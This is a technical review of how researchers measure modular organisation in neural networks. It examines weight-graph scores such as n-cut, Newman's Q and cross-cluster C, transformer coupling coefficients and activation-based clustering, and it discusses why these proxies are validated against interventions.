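# Validating Proxy Measures of Modular Organisation in Large Neural Networks

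## What modules and coupling are, and why they are measured indirectly

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A training algorithm sets those values by feeding the function examples, measuring the error in its output and shifting each value slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the training procedure and the network's overall shape, but they do not choose how the trained network divides up its work, and this is hard to see from the values themselves. Researchers therefore have to investigate empirically whether a large network has parts that do separate jobs, and how strongly those parts depend on one another. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks.

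Whether language models are modular is still an open question. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reported an organisation that mirrors the specialised networks of the human brain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) had argued more cautiously that the parts engineers draw in their diagrams are not natural places to divide a network, and that nobody yet knows how best to divide one. Any claim that a network is modular relies on a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and that researchers use in place of the property they care about, so the claim can be no more reliable than the proxy.

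### The parts of a network

The smallest working part of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function to produce its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while activations depend on the input to the network. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of earlier layers.

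Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Two components in each layer change that list. Attention heads, several to a layer, bring in information from the lists of other tokens. A feed-forward block, which holds the layer's neurons, then works on each token's list separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the arithmetic of one layer in a form that comes down to this:

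output = input + Attention(input) + FeedForward(input + Attention(input))

The plus signs mean that each component adds to the list rather than overwriting it, so the list at any depth equals the token's starting list plus every contribution made so far. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it as a "communication channel" because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

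A shared stream makes modules harder to find. A neuron in layer 3 can directly influence a neuron in layer 30, so the order of the layers is a poor guide to which parts work together. Elhage and colleagues capture these long-range links with "virtual weights", which they calculate by multiplying the weights with which one component writes to the stream by the weights with which a later component reads from it. Signals from unrelated neurons also have to share the stream's limited dimensions. In their example of a 50-layer transformer, the stream at layer 25 has about a hundred neurons before it for each of its dimensions, and about as many after it.

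Some models replace the feed-forward block with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) examined three such models in *From Observation to Intervention*. One of them, OLMoE, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. Below, neurons, attention heads and experts are all called "units".

A single unit often has more than one function. Barez and colleagues describe polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. This complicates any method that sorts units into separate groups, since a neuron with two functions belongs in two groups.

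### Structure without function

A module is a set of units in a network that does a separable job and depends little on the units outside it. Coupling is how much a change in one part of a network alters what another part does. Both are matters of degree. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, require only "relatively independent" subsystems with loose coupling between them, and a module in a trained network will rarely be completely independent of the rest of the network.

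The definition covers both independence and function, and researchers have a separate term for each. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are strong within groups of units and weak between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which separate groups of units carry out separate sub-tasks. Structural modularity may not imply functional modularity, although it is natural to expect two halves of a network with few or weak connections between them to do different work.

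Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network for which this inference fails. It had two halves of 25 neurons, each densely wired inside and sparsely wired to the other. Each half received a picture of a different handwritten digit. The right answer was one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore recognise its own digit and pass a single bit, odd or even, to the other. The researchers varied the number of links between the halves and scored the wiring with Newman's Q, which compares the share of connections inside groups with the share expected by chance and cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal groups. A Q above 0.4 counts as very modular. For this network it means that fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-links exist, or at most 69 in each direction. Even then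 the halves specialised only weakly, by three separate measures, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum.

The networks were tiny, the task was artificial, and Béna and Goodman did not try other scores for the wiring. But the task was about as favourable to a division of labour as possible, and one counterexample shows that clustered wiring does not guarantee separate jobs. Specialised function can also arise without modular wiring, as it did in earlier studies they cite.

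A strong individual connection can mislead in the same way. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer whose connections researchers rewrote as virtual weights. The largest weight leading directly from the token "IN" to a possible next token favoured "utions". That sequence never occurs in the training text, so the connection could only make predictions worse. The likely cause is that the model has to represent relations among 4,096 tokens in a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, which creates accidental connections. Across the whole model, both useful and harmful connections occurred at every size of weight.

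### What a modular network would be good for

According to Amer and Maul, when each module has its own sub-task, faults are easier to find and repair, and a designer can add functions without disturbing existing ones. Sharkey and colleagues hope to monitor trained AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, change their internal mechanisms, and predict what they will do in untested situations. All of these would be easier if the relevant computation were in one identifiable part of the network. A monitor could watch a few thousand neurons instead of several hundred thousand, and researchers could remove one ability without affecting the rest.

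Whether that works depends on how the groups are coupled as much as on the jobs they do. If altering one group changes the behaviour of ten others, the edit is not local. Barez and colleagues also caution that even when researchers have found a mechanism and confirmed it by experiment, they cannot always control the behaviour reliably by intervening on it. Separable parts would therefore help with control but would not guarantee it.

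### Why nobody tests everything

Researchers use proxies to find modules because measuring the coupling between every pair of units would take too long. Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, has 458,752 feed-forward neurons (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026, *Decodable but Not Detachable*). A set of *n* neurons has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so Mistral-7B has about 105 billion. Testing a thousand pairs every second would take more than three years for a single text, and a fair test needs many texts.

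Switching off one neuron and recording all the others shows its effect on every neuron downstream in a single run, so 458,752 runs per text would cover all one-way effects. These runs can miss joint effects, though. If two neurons can each compensate for the loss of the other, switching off either one changes almost nothing, and their shared function shows up only when both are switched off. Finding such effects means testing all 105 billion pairs, and three neurons can compensate for one another as easily as two.

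Pairs are also easier to handle than modules, because a module is a group. There are 2 to the power 458,751, less one, ways to split Mistral-7B's neurons into just two groups, a number with about 138,000 digits. Allowing more groups makes the number even larger. Amer and Maul point out that finding the division of a network with the densest links inside groups and the sparsest between them is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method is both exact and fast on large networks. That problem concerns only the network's connections, and working out what the groups do is a further task.

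To save compute, researchers calculate a measure for all units or connections at once, from the weights, the recorded activations or some other by-product of running the model, and use it to guide the grouping. They then run the compute-intensive experiments on a small sample, if at all.

### Association and intervention

Many proxies measure association, meaning which activity occurs together when the network runs undisturbed. Suppose one group of neurons responds to legal vocabulary and another to numbered lists. Contracts contain both, so the two groups will be active together on thousands of documents, although neither uses the other's output. These proxies can also miss strong coupling, because if activity in one group suppresses another, the two will seldom be active at the same time.

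In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes part of a network, for example by switching off a group of units or replacing its activations with others, and measures what happens elsewhere. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish interventions from other kinds of evidence. The bottom rung, association, concerns whether A correlates with B. The middle rung, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns whether changing A would have changed B for one particular input. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

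Their worked example is refusal, where a model declines to carry out a harmful request. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it, because something in an earlier layer may be driving both the activations and the refusal. If replacing those activations changes the rate of refusal, then they do affect refusal under the conditions tested. It still does not follow that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

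A claim about modules belongs on the middle rung because it predicts the effects of interventions. If a group does a separable job, disabling it should impair that job and leave others intact. If it depends little on its surroundings, it should keep working when they are altered. Béna and Goodman also distinguish observation from intervention in brains, using criteria adapted from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Recordings of activity show whether a region responds only to certain kinds of input, while lesions show whether damage to one region leaves the others working. They cite the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, who compare recording to filming a car's speedometer, which would show how fast the car is going but very little about what makes it move.

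Much current work still names modules by association. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) labels groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-3B by using a language model to summarise the texts that activate each group most. A label such as "Algorithmic Programming" describes those texts, but on its own it does not show whether the model would program worse without that group.

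The gap between the rungs shows up in experiments. Armstrong and colleagues could tell from a model's activations which academic field a question came from, with better than 85 per cent accuracy, yet among 939,008 neurons in three models they found none with more than 60 per cent of its activity on a single field. They also cite Le and Li's finding that neurons an earlier method had identified as specific to one language, because they were most active on it, proved unnecessary for that language when the researchers intervened on them. Similarly, Engmann and colleagues found that statistics on how often and how strongly the router uses each expert did not predict the damage from removing it. Associational measures take little compute and suggest where to look, but an associational proxy for modules must be validated by showing that it predicts the results of interventions.

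### What a proxy can be checked against

Researchers can check a proxy against ground truth, meaning structure that is known because someone built it in. They can wire a small network in two halves, or train it to imitate a simpler system whose connections are known, and then see whether the proxy recovers that structure. Béna and Goodman recommend artificial networks for this because researchers can discard early any measure that gives incoherent results under perfect control. The ground truth covers only what was built in, however. Béna and Goodman imposed the wiring of their own network, so they knew its structural modularity exactly, but they still had to measure its division of labour.

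The other check is a reference standard, a stronger measurement, usually an intervention, that is used when ground truth is missing. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how the two relate. In earlier work, the same team trained a toy network to imitate a larger model with known, sparse connections, and found that a weight's effect on the loss, the measure of prediction error, predicted whether the weight belonged to the intended circuit. The one-layer transformer learned from real text, so it had no intended circuit to compare with. The team therefore removed weights, measured the change in loss, and used the result to judge scores that are easier to compute. Ground truth in the toy network gave them a reason to trust the reference standard in the transformer, though only as far as the two networks are alike.

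A reference standard can also leave much undecided. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) finds thousands of neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B and tests them by intervention. A group is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the group acts alone. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed both tests, within at least one layer, on 10.3 per cent of held-out prompts. This is direct evidence of small working groups for those prompts, but for the rest it is unclear whether no such group exists, whether the groups are larger or spread over several layers, or whether the method missed them.

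No large trained model has ground truth about its modules, because its organisation is learned in training, not designed. As Joshi and colleagues put it, interpretability "lacks true concept labels". Researchers can plant a part in a large model by training it further, which gives them a known target for testing a proxy. This does not reveal how the rest of the model is organised, and a planted part may be easier to find than parts that formed during the original training.

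## Scoring the weights as a graph

The proxies for modular organisation that require the least compute use only a trained model's weights, which can be read without running the model. They treat the network as a graph, a set of linked nodes, and apply methods that network scientists developed to find communities among people, web pages or proteins. Earlier researchers had grouped neurons by their weights, but Filan, Casper and colleagues noted in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) that none of them had shown trained networks to be more modular than random ones. Their own procedure includes that comparison.

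### From a network to a score

The simplest case is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which consists only of layers of neurons, each feeding the next. The team made every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the output units, and linked neurons in adjacent layers. The strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight, so a weight of −2 counts as much as a weight of 2, and links have no direction. The graph omits the biases, which are constants that neurons add to their totals before producing an activation. As a result, the links of a neuron with a large negative bias count in full, even though the neuron may never become active on any input.

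Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and each layer outputs a stack of filtered images called channels. For these networks, the team used channels as nodes. The strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the part of the filter that connects them.

Spectral clustering then sorts the nodes into groups. It finds the 12 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix *I* − *D*⁻¹*A*, where *A* is the matrix of link strengths, *D* is the diagonal matrix of each node's total link strength, and *I* is the identity matrix. Each node's entries in these eigenvectors are its 12 coordinates, and nodes with strong mutual links tend to land close together. If the network consisted of 12 disconnected pieces, all the nodes in a piece would land on the same point. The k-means algorithm then divides the points into 12 clusters.

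The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores the result:

n-cut = sum over groups *s* of out(*s*) / vol(*s*)

Here out(*s*) is the total strength of the links that leave group *s*, and vol(*s*) is the sum of the link strengths of all its nodes, so a link inside the group counts twice, once for each end. Dividing n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads outside. With 12 groups, n-cut is 0 if no links cross between groups and about 11 if nodes are randomly assigned to groups of equal size. Untrained MLPs scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

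To build a null model, the team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, then clustered and scored the shuffled network in the same way. Shuffling preserves how many large and small weights each layer has but destroys the pattern of which neuron connects to which. They did this 50 times for each small network and 100 times for each large one. A network that scores better than all 50 of its shuffles gets a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02.

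### Results for image classifiers

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), using five networks for each training recipe. They scored the networks, pruned them by gradually deleting 90 per cent of the weights during further training, and scored them again. After pruning, the plainly trained digit networks had an average n-cut of 8.88, compared with 9.18 for their shuffles, and each of the five had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. The gap was wider for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, with averages of 8.35 for the networks and 9.25 for their shuffles.

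Penalties on large weights gave erratic results. Under an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero, no MLP trained on either dataset beat all its shuffles. The pruned digit networks scored 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. This is probably because shuffling scatters the few strong weights and leaves many small clumps with almost no connection to the rest.

Under an L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights, some of the trained MLPs had an n-cut near zero because the clustering had split off small groups of neurons that were effectively disconnected from the network. The team discarded these networks and retrained until the n-cut was well above zero, since the low scores did not reflect the bulk of the network. That is a reasonable judgement, but the n-cut alone could not have justified it. They say only that this happened "occasionally", so the reported L2 averages cover an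 unknown fraction of the networks that the training procedure produced.

Convolutional networks beat their shuffles less often. Of the small ones trained on digits and clothing, only those with an L2 penalty and no pruning did so consistently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a larger network did so reliably only with both dropout and pruning, scoring 6.34 against 7.98 for its shuffles. With neither, it scored 8.19 and its shuffles averaged 3.82. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, tested MLPs on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Of the ten networks trained without dropout, one was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffles and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

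The team also downloaded six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

| Network | n-cut | Shuffled copies (mean ± standard deviation) | Trained network lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.9% |
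| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 1.1% |

Judging by the p-values, the first five networks scored lower than all 100 of their shuffles, and Inception-V3 scored lower than 99. But the shuffles of a large network can all score nearly alike, so a very small difference can be highly statistically significant. ResNet-34, for example, scores dozens of standard deviations below its shuffles, but the difference is less than 1 per cent.

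The low absolute scores at the bottom of the table also need careful interpretation. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low score to its architecture, which has parallel branches by design. Depth may also contribute, because n-cut is low for any group made of several consecutive layers. For example, a plain chain of 50 layers with equal total weight between neighbouring layers has an n-cut of about 2.7 when cut crosswise into 12 blocks of about four layers, even though no layer contains separate parts.

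Filan and colleagues also trained MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels. Given 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Given 3,000, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, averaging 8.75 against 9.15, about the same gap as for digits. The team concludes that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorisation. Random labels have no natural sub-tasks, though different neurons might still memorise different images, so a network can have a significantly low n-cut without any division of labour that a researcher would recognise. The team also designed several tasks with separable parts, such as images made of two halves, with mixed results. MLPs that learned 512 polynomials built from the same few terms usually had lower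 n-cuts than their shuffles. But MLPs trained on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either kind alone, although the team had initially expected a lower score than both.

### Q, C and the "highly enmeshed" networks

Newman's Q, the older and more widely used score, subtracts the expected share of links inside groups from the actual share:

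Q = sum over groups *s* of [ in(*s*)/*m* − (vol(*s*)/2*m*)² ]

Here in(*s*) is the total strength of the links inside group *s*, and *m* is the total strength of all links in the graph. The second term is the share expected to fall inside the group if the links were rewired at random while keeping each node's total link strength. A network treated as a single group has a Q of 0, and Q cannot exceed 1.

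Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, wanted a score that they could also use as a training target, and defined C:

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

They computed C for one weight matrix at a time, after sorting the neurons on each side of it into *k* groups with a modified version of the spectral method. Squaring the weights gives large ones more influence. If the groups are arbitrary and equal in size, C is about 1/*k*.

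On an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, C was about 0.6 with two groups, where chance gives 0.5, so about two-fifths of the squared weight ran between the groups. The team called such clusters "highly enmeshed". Grouping weights that changed together during training, instead of using the weights themselves, helped only a little. Results were similar in Pythia-70m, a small language model, where C was 0.60 with two groups. With four, five, six and eight groups, C was 0.24, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.12, all within about 0.01 of chance.

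The chance-level scores may partly reflect the method. As printed, the algorithm runs k-means separately on the two sides of the matrix and does not specify how to pair input groups with output groups. An arbitrary pairing would give scores near 1/*k* whatever the weights. The score of 0.60 is probably less than 0.1 above chance, because a clustering algorithm chooses groups to suit the weights and should find groups with a C somewhat above 0.5 even in random weights.

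Networks can be both "more clusterable than their shuffles" and "highly enmeshed". In the pruned digit networks, 74 per cent of a typical group's link strength led out of the group (the n-cut divided by 12), compared with 76.5 per cent in the shuffles. The difference was about ten standard deviations of the shuffled scores, so training had certainly arranged the weights in some non-random way. Even so, the 2020 version described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, also start from the view that ordinary networks "appear to mix all processing".

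The absolute figure matters more for monitoring or editing one part of a model. A group with 74 per cent of its link strength in connections to the rest of the model is about as entangled as one with 76 per cent.

### Two scores for the same function

All three scores depend on the sizes of individual weights, and those sizes are partly arbitrary. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which outputs a neuron's total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by 10 makes its activation 10 times larger. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change, so the network computes the same function.

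Consider one layer of weights from two neurons, a1 and a2, to two others, b1 and b2. The strong weights are a1–b1 and a2–b2, both 1. The weak ones are a1–b2 and a2–b1, both 0.1. The natural groups are {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}. Each has a volume of 2.2, of which 0.2 leads out, so:

n-cut = 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2 = 0.18

Q = 2/2.2 − (2.2/4.4)² − (2.2/4.4)² = 0.41

Now multiply b1's incoming weights and bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10. On this layer, a1–b1 becomes 10 and a2–b1 becomes 1. The volumes are now 21.1 and 3.1, and 1.1 leads out of each group:

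n-cut = 1.1/21.1 + 1.1/3.1 = 0.41

Q = 11/12.1 − (21.1/24.2)² − (3.1/24.2)² = 0.13

The same two groups are still the best split, but n-cut has more than doubled and Q has fallen by two-thirds. By the usual rule of thumb, a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 indicates real modules, so the layer no longer counts as modular, even though the network does exactly what it did before.

C stays at 0.99 in this example because b1 and b2 have equally clean inputs. If a2–b1 had started at 1, the same rescaling would have lowered C from 0.66 to 0.50.

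Comparing the score with those of shuffled weights does not remove the problem, because shuffling redistributes the rescaled weights. With only four weights, every arrangement can be checked, and the share that scores as well as the real one rises from one-third before the rescaling to two-thirds after it.

Filan and colleagues addressed this freedom when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, because training could otherwise have lowered the score by rescaling alone. After every training step, they scaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to a combined length of √2 and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. This gives both versions of the example the same weights, and so the same scores. They did not describe doing this for the networks they trained in the ordinary way, apart from a correction in convolutional networks for batch normalisation, a rescaling step built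 into many of them.

Qian and colleagues scale each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 before clustering. In the example, this restores the original 0.18 and 0.41 on the layer shown. It only partly solves the problem, because b1's outgoing weights are still a tenth of their former size when the next layer is scaled.

The exchange is exact only for ReLU and closely related activation functions. It does not hold for smooth ones such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses, but the gated feed-forward blocks in many current language models allow a similar exchange.

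### Finding the groups

Even with well-scaled weights, the score depends on the groups, and the search for good groups has known faults. Many studies look for the grouping with the highest Q, often using the fast Louvain heuristic. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) proves that this grouping can hide real modules by merging them. The paper's example is a ring of 30 cliques, each with five fully connected nodes and a single link to the next clique. Any sensible method should find 30 modules, which gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs raises Q to 0.888.

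Maximising Q can merge small modules in a large network because Q compares the links between two groups with the number expected by chance. For small groups that number is very small, so a single link between them exceeds it and merging them raises the score. In a network with *L* links, Q can miss a module with fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links, even if it is a perfect clique. Modules with more outside links can be missed with up to *L*/4 internal links. If the 7 billion weights of Mistral-7B were links of equal strength, the lower threshold would be about 59,000 links.

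Neural networks may partly avoid the resolution limit. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) took a ring of cliques and kept each clique's total outside strength the same, but spread it thinly over links to every other clique. The resolution limit disappeared because the links between groups now roughly matched what chance would predict. An unpruned layer, in which every neuron has at least a faint link to every neuron in the next, looks more like this version, while a heavily pruned network looks more like the original ring.

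Some researchers add a parameter to Q that sets the preferred module size. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed that this does not solve the problem, because such scores favour merging small modules and splitting large ones at the same time.

Good and colleagues also showed that many groupings score almost as well as the best one. If a network has *k* similar modules, merging any two of them lowers Q by at most 2/*k*², which is 0.005 for 20 modules. Such merges produce at least 2 to the power *k* − 1 groupings, or more than half a million for 20 modules. More modular networks have more of these near-equal groupings. In three real metabolic networks, high-scoring groupings put different nodes in the largest modules. A researcher who runs the search once and names the resulting groups may be describing one of many equally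 good answers. Good and colleagues expected other module-finding methods to behave similarly. Filan and colleagues did find clustering less stable on the ImageNet networks, and restarted k-means 100 times instead of 10.

One also cannot safely compare Q between two networks, because its maximum rises with network size and the number of modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy add that a Q value means little unless compared with the Q of a random graph of the same size, which can itself be high.

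Spectral clustering with n-cut avoids the resolution limit in this form by fixing the number of groups in advance, but then someone has to choose the number. Filan and colleagues used 12 and tested four other values on pruned MLPs. These are the results for digits without dropout:

| Groups | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Share of link strength leaving a group | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
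|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 17% | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 50% | 7 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 65% | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 71% | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 8.880 | 9.183 | 74% | 5 of 5 |

With two groups, none of the networks in any condition was significantly clusterable, and the team conjectured that their results hold for any number of groups that is not too small. The two groups were probably just the front and back of the network. Cutting these MLPs between the first and second hidden layers gives an n-cut of about 0.34 if weights have the same average size in every layer, and the measured values were between 0.31 and 0.33. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change the layer's total, so it cannot change the score of such a cut, which may explain the lack of significance.

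*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports a related failure with Q, in which Louvain groupings of MLPs covered too few layers and ignored the direction in which the network processes information. Researchers usually hope to find a set of neurons that runs through several layers and does one job alongside other sets, and neither kind of group fits that description.

Golechha and colleagues chose four groups for most of their work, called the choice arbitrary, and recommended trying several values. Qian and colleagues choose the number by sorting the eigenvalues and finding the largest jump between neighbours. Each eigenvalue near 0 corresponds to a separate cluster, so four near-zero values followed by a jump to nearly 1 indicate four modules. This method produced a clear number of modules for a small network that had learned four unrelated functions in separate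 channels, but not when the same network had learned them in a mixed way. Large trained networks probably resemble the mixed case.

### Transformers

Filan and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left other domains to future work. Their graph is hard to apply to a transformer mainly because of the shared residual stream. No weight directly joins a neuron in one feed-forward block to a neuron in the next, and a complete graph would need links that skip layers. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), researchers usually take attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the nodes, although some recent work uses single neurons or features that a separate model learns from the activations.

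One way around the obstacle is to score single matrices, as Golechha and colleagues did. In a feed-forward matrix, the nodes on one side are neurons and those on the other are coordinates of the residual stream. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) avoid calling these coordinates neurons because they are "bookkeeping channels of a shared workspace" and not separate computing elements.

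The choice of coordinates is nearly arbitrary, and this matters more than the size of individual weights. If a1 and a2 in the worked example are stream coordinates, we can rotate the stream by 45 degrees, along with everything that reads from it or writes to it. The model still computes the same function, leaving aside the normalisation steps, which treat coordinates separately. But every weight in the example becomes 0.64 or 0.78 in size, n-cut rises from 0.18 to 1.0, and C falls from 0.99 to 0.5, which is exactly chance. A near-chance C on a feed-forward matrix is therefore weak evidence that its neurons are enmeshed.

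Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, avoids coordinates altogether. Wang's "coupling coefficient" generalises a score that Elhage and colleagues had used for pairs of attention heads:

coupling coefficient = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

*W* is the matrix through which one component writes to the stream, *R* is the matrix through which a later one reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons, the coefficient measures how closely the direction in which one writes matches the direction in which the other reads. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating the stream or rescaling a neuron does not change it. It therefore ignores how strongly a component writes, so a neuron that writes weakly can have the same coefficient as one that writes strongly. Under a null model in which one component's directions are random, the squared coefficient averages exactly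 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the stream.

Wang mapped all of GPT-2 small's roughly 630 million pairs of components in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Pythia-6.9B, with 130 billion pairs, took 11 minutes. Across the models, between 70 and 89 per cent of head pairs were far from chance. Some were well below it, meaning the two heads' directions overlapped less than chance would predict. As with n-cut, "far from chance" refers to statistical significance. When chance is 1/768, as in GPT-2 small, a squared coefficient can be many standard deviations above it and still be small.

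Wang then grouped the heads into communities and tested one that contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating this community removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy from its context. This is a better check than any that n-cut has had on an ordinary trained network, because it connects a group found in the weights to a loss of function. However, it covers only one community, whose function researchers already knew.

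The results also depend on which links a researcher chooses. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) builds two graphs over the same attention heads, one from a score for how heads build on each other's output and the other from a score for how they preserve information. The first graph was more globally connected, and the second tended to form tighter local clusters.

Fernando and Guitchounts compared the main directions in which one layer changes the residual stream with the main directions to which the next layer is sensitive. In three language models of several billion weights, the overlap was at or near what would be expected for random directions. This need not contradict Wang, since individual heads can be well aligned even when whole layers are not. But it suggests that a graph with links only between adjacent layers, like the one for MLPs, would leave out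 much of a transformer's organisation.

Wang presents the map as showing the channels that the weights permit, whether or not a given text uses them. Some of these channels, such as the strong link from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer transformer, may be accidental results of many features sharing the residual stream. Accidental channels can also have high coupling coefficients, so a high coefficient does not show that the model relies on a channel.

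## Grouping units by what they respond to and what they affect

Weights alone do not show how a network behaves on real inputs, so researchers also run it on a dataset and group units by their activity. In the simplest version, they record the activations of *n* units on many inputs, then compute the correlation between every pair of units. A correlation of 1 means that two units rise and fall together, and −1 means that one rises whenever the other falls. Researchers can treat the resulting *n* × *n* table as a graph with correlations for links and cluster it with the tools they use on weights, such as spectral clustering or a search for the grouping with the highest Q.

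*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) clusters neurons in image classifiers by the squared Spearman correlation of their activations, and compares the results with clusters from weights. Spearman correlation compares the rank order of activations instead of their values. Unlike a weight graph, this method can link any two neurons, however many layers lie between them, so it also suits transformers. The rescaling that changed n-cut and Q in the earlier worked example has no effect here, because multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 leaves their ranks unchanged. The computation is manageable because correlating every pair takes one run over the dataset and some very large matrix multiplications, not a separate experiment for each pair.

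Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so two neurons whose activations always move in opposite directions count as just as similar as two whose activations always move together. Correlation also measures only association, which depends on the inputs, so the choice of dataset partly determines which groups a researcher finds.

Groups in the activations need not match groups in the weights. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained small recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. Subgroups of neurons became distinct in their correlations earlier in training than in their weights. However, the training penalised mutual information between the subgroups, a measure of how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. This pushed the activations apart directly and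 the weights only indirectly, so ordinary training may not produce the same order.

### Responding alike and affecting outputs alike

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) distinguishes upstream similarity, where units respond similarly to inputs, from downstream similarity, where they affect the network's outputs similarly. For example, two neurons in a digit classifier might both respond to a closed loop, but one raises the score for 6 and the other raises the score for 8. They are similar upstream but not downstream. If one neuron responds to a loop and another to a slanted stroke, but both raise the score for 9, they are similar only downstream.

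Lange and colleagues defined two measures of each kind. Each measure averages a quantity for a pair of units over a set of test inputs, then takes the absolute value. Below, *h* is a unit's activation, and ∂*y*/∂*h* is the rate at which *y* changes when *h* changes slightly.

| Measure | Quantity averaged over inputs | Large when |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance (upstream) | (*hᵢ* − mean of *hᵢ*) × (*hⱼ* − mean of *hⱼ*) | the two activations vary together |
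| Input sensitivity (upstream) | sum over pixels *x* of ∂*hᵢ*/∂*x* × ∂*hⱼ*/∂*x* | the same pixels drive both units |
| Output sensitivity (downstream) | sum over outputs *y* of ∂*y*/∂*hᵢ* × ∂*y*/∂*hⱼ* | both units push the same outputs |
| Loss Hessian (downstream) | ∂²*L*/∂*hᵢ*∂*hⱼ*, where *L* is the loss | one unit's effect on the loss depends on the other |

Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides a pair's score by the geometric mean of the two units' scores with themselves. This stops a few highly variable units from dominating and turns covariance into the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. There are eight measures in all. The downstream ones come closer to an intervention than correlation does, because a derivative predicts the effect of a small change to a unit. That prediction can be wrong for ablation, which makes a large change.

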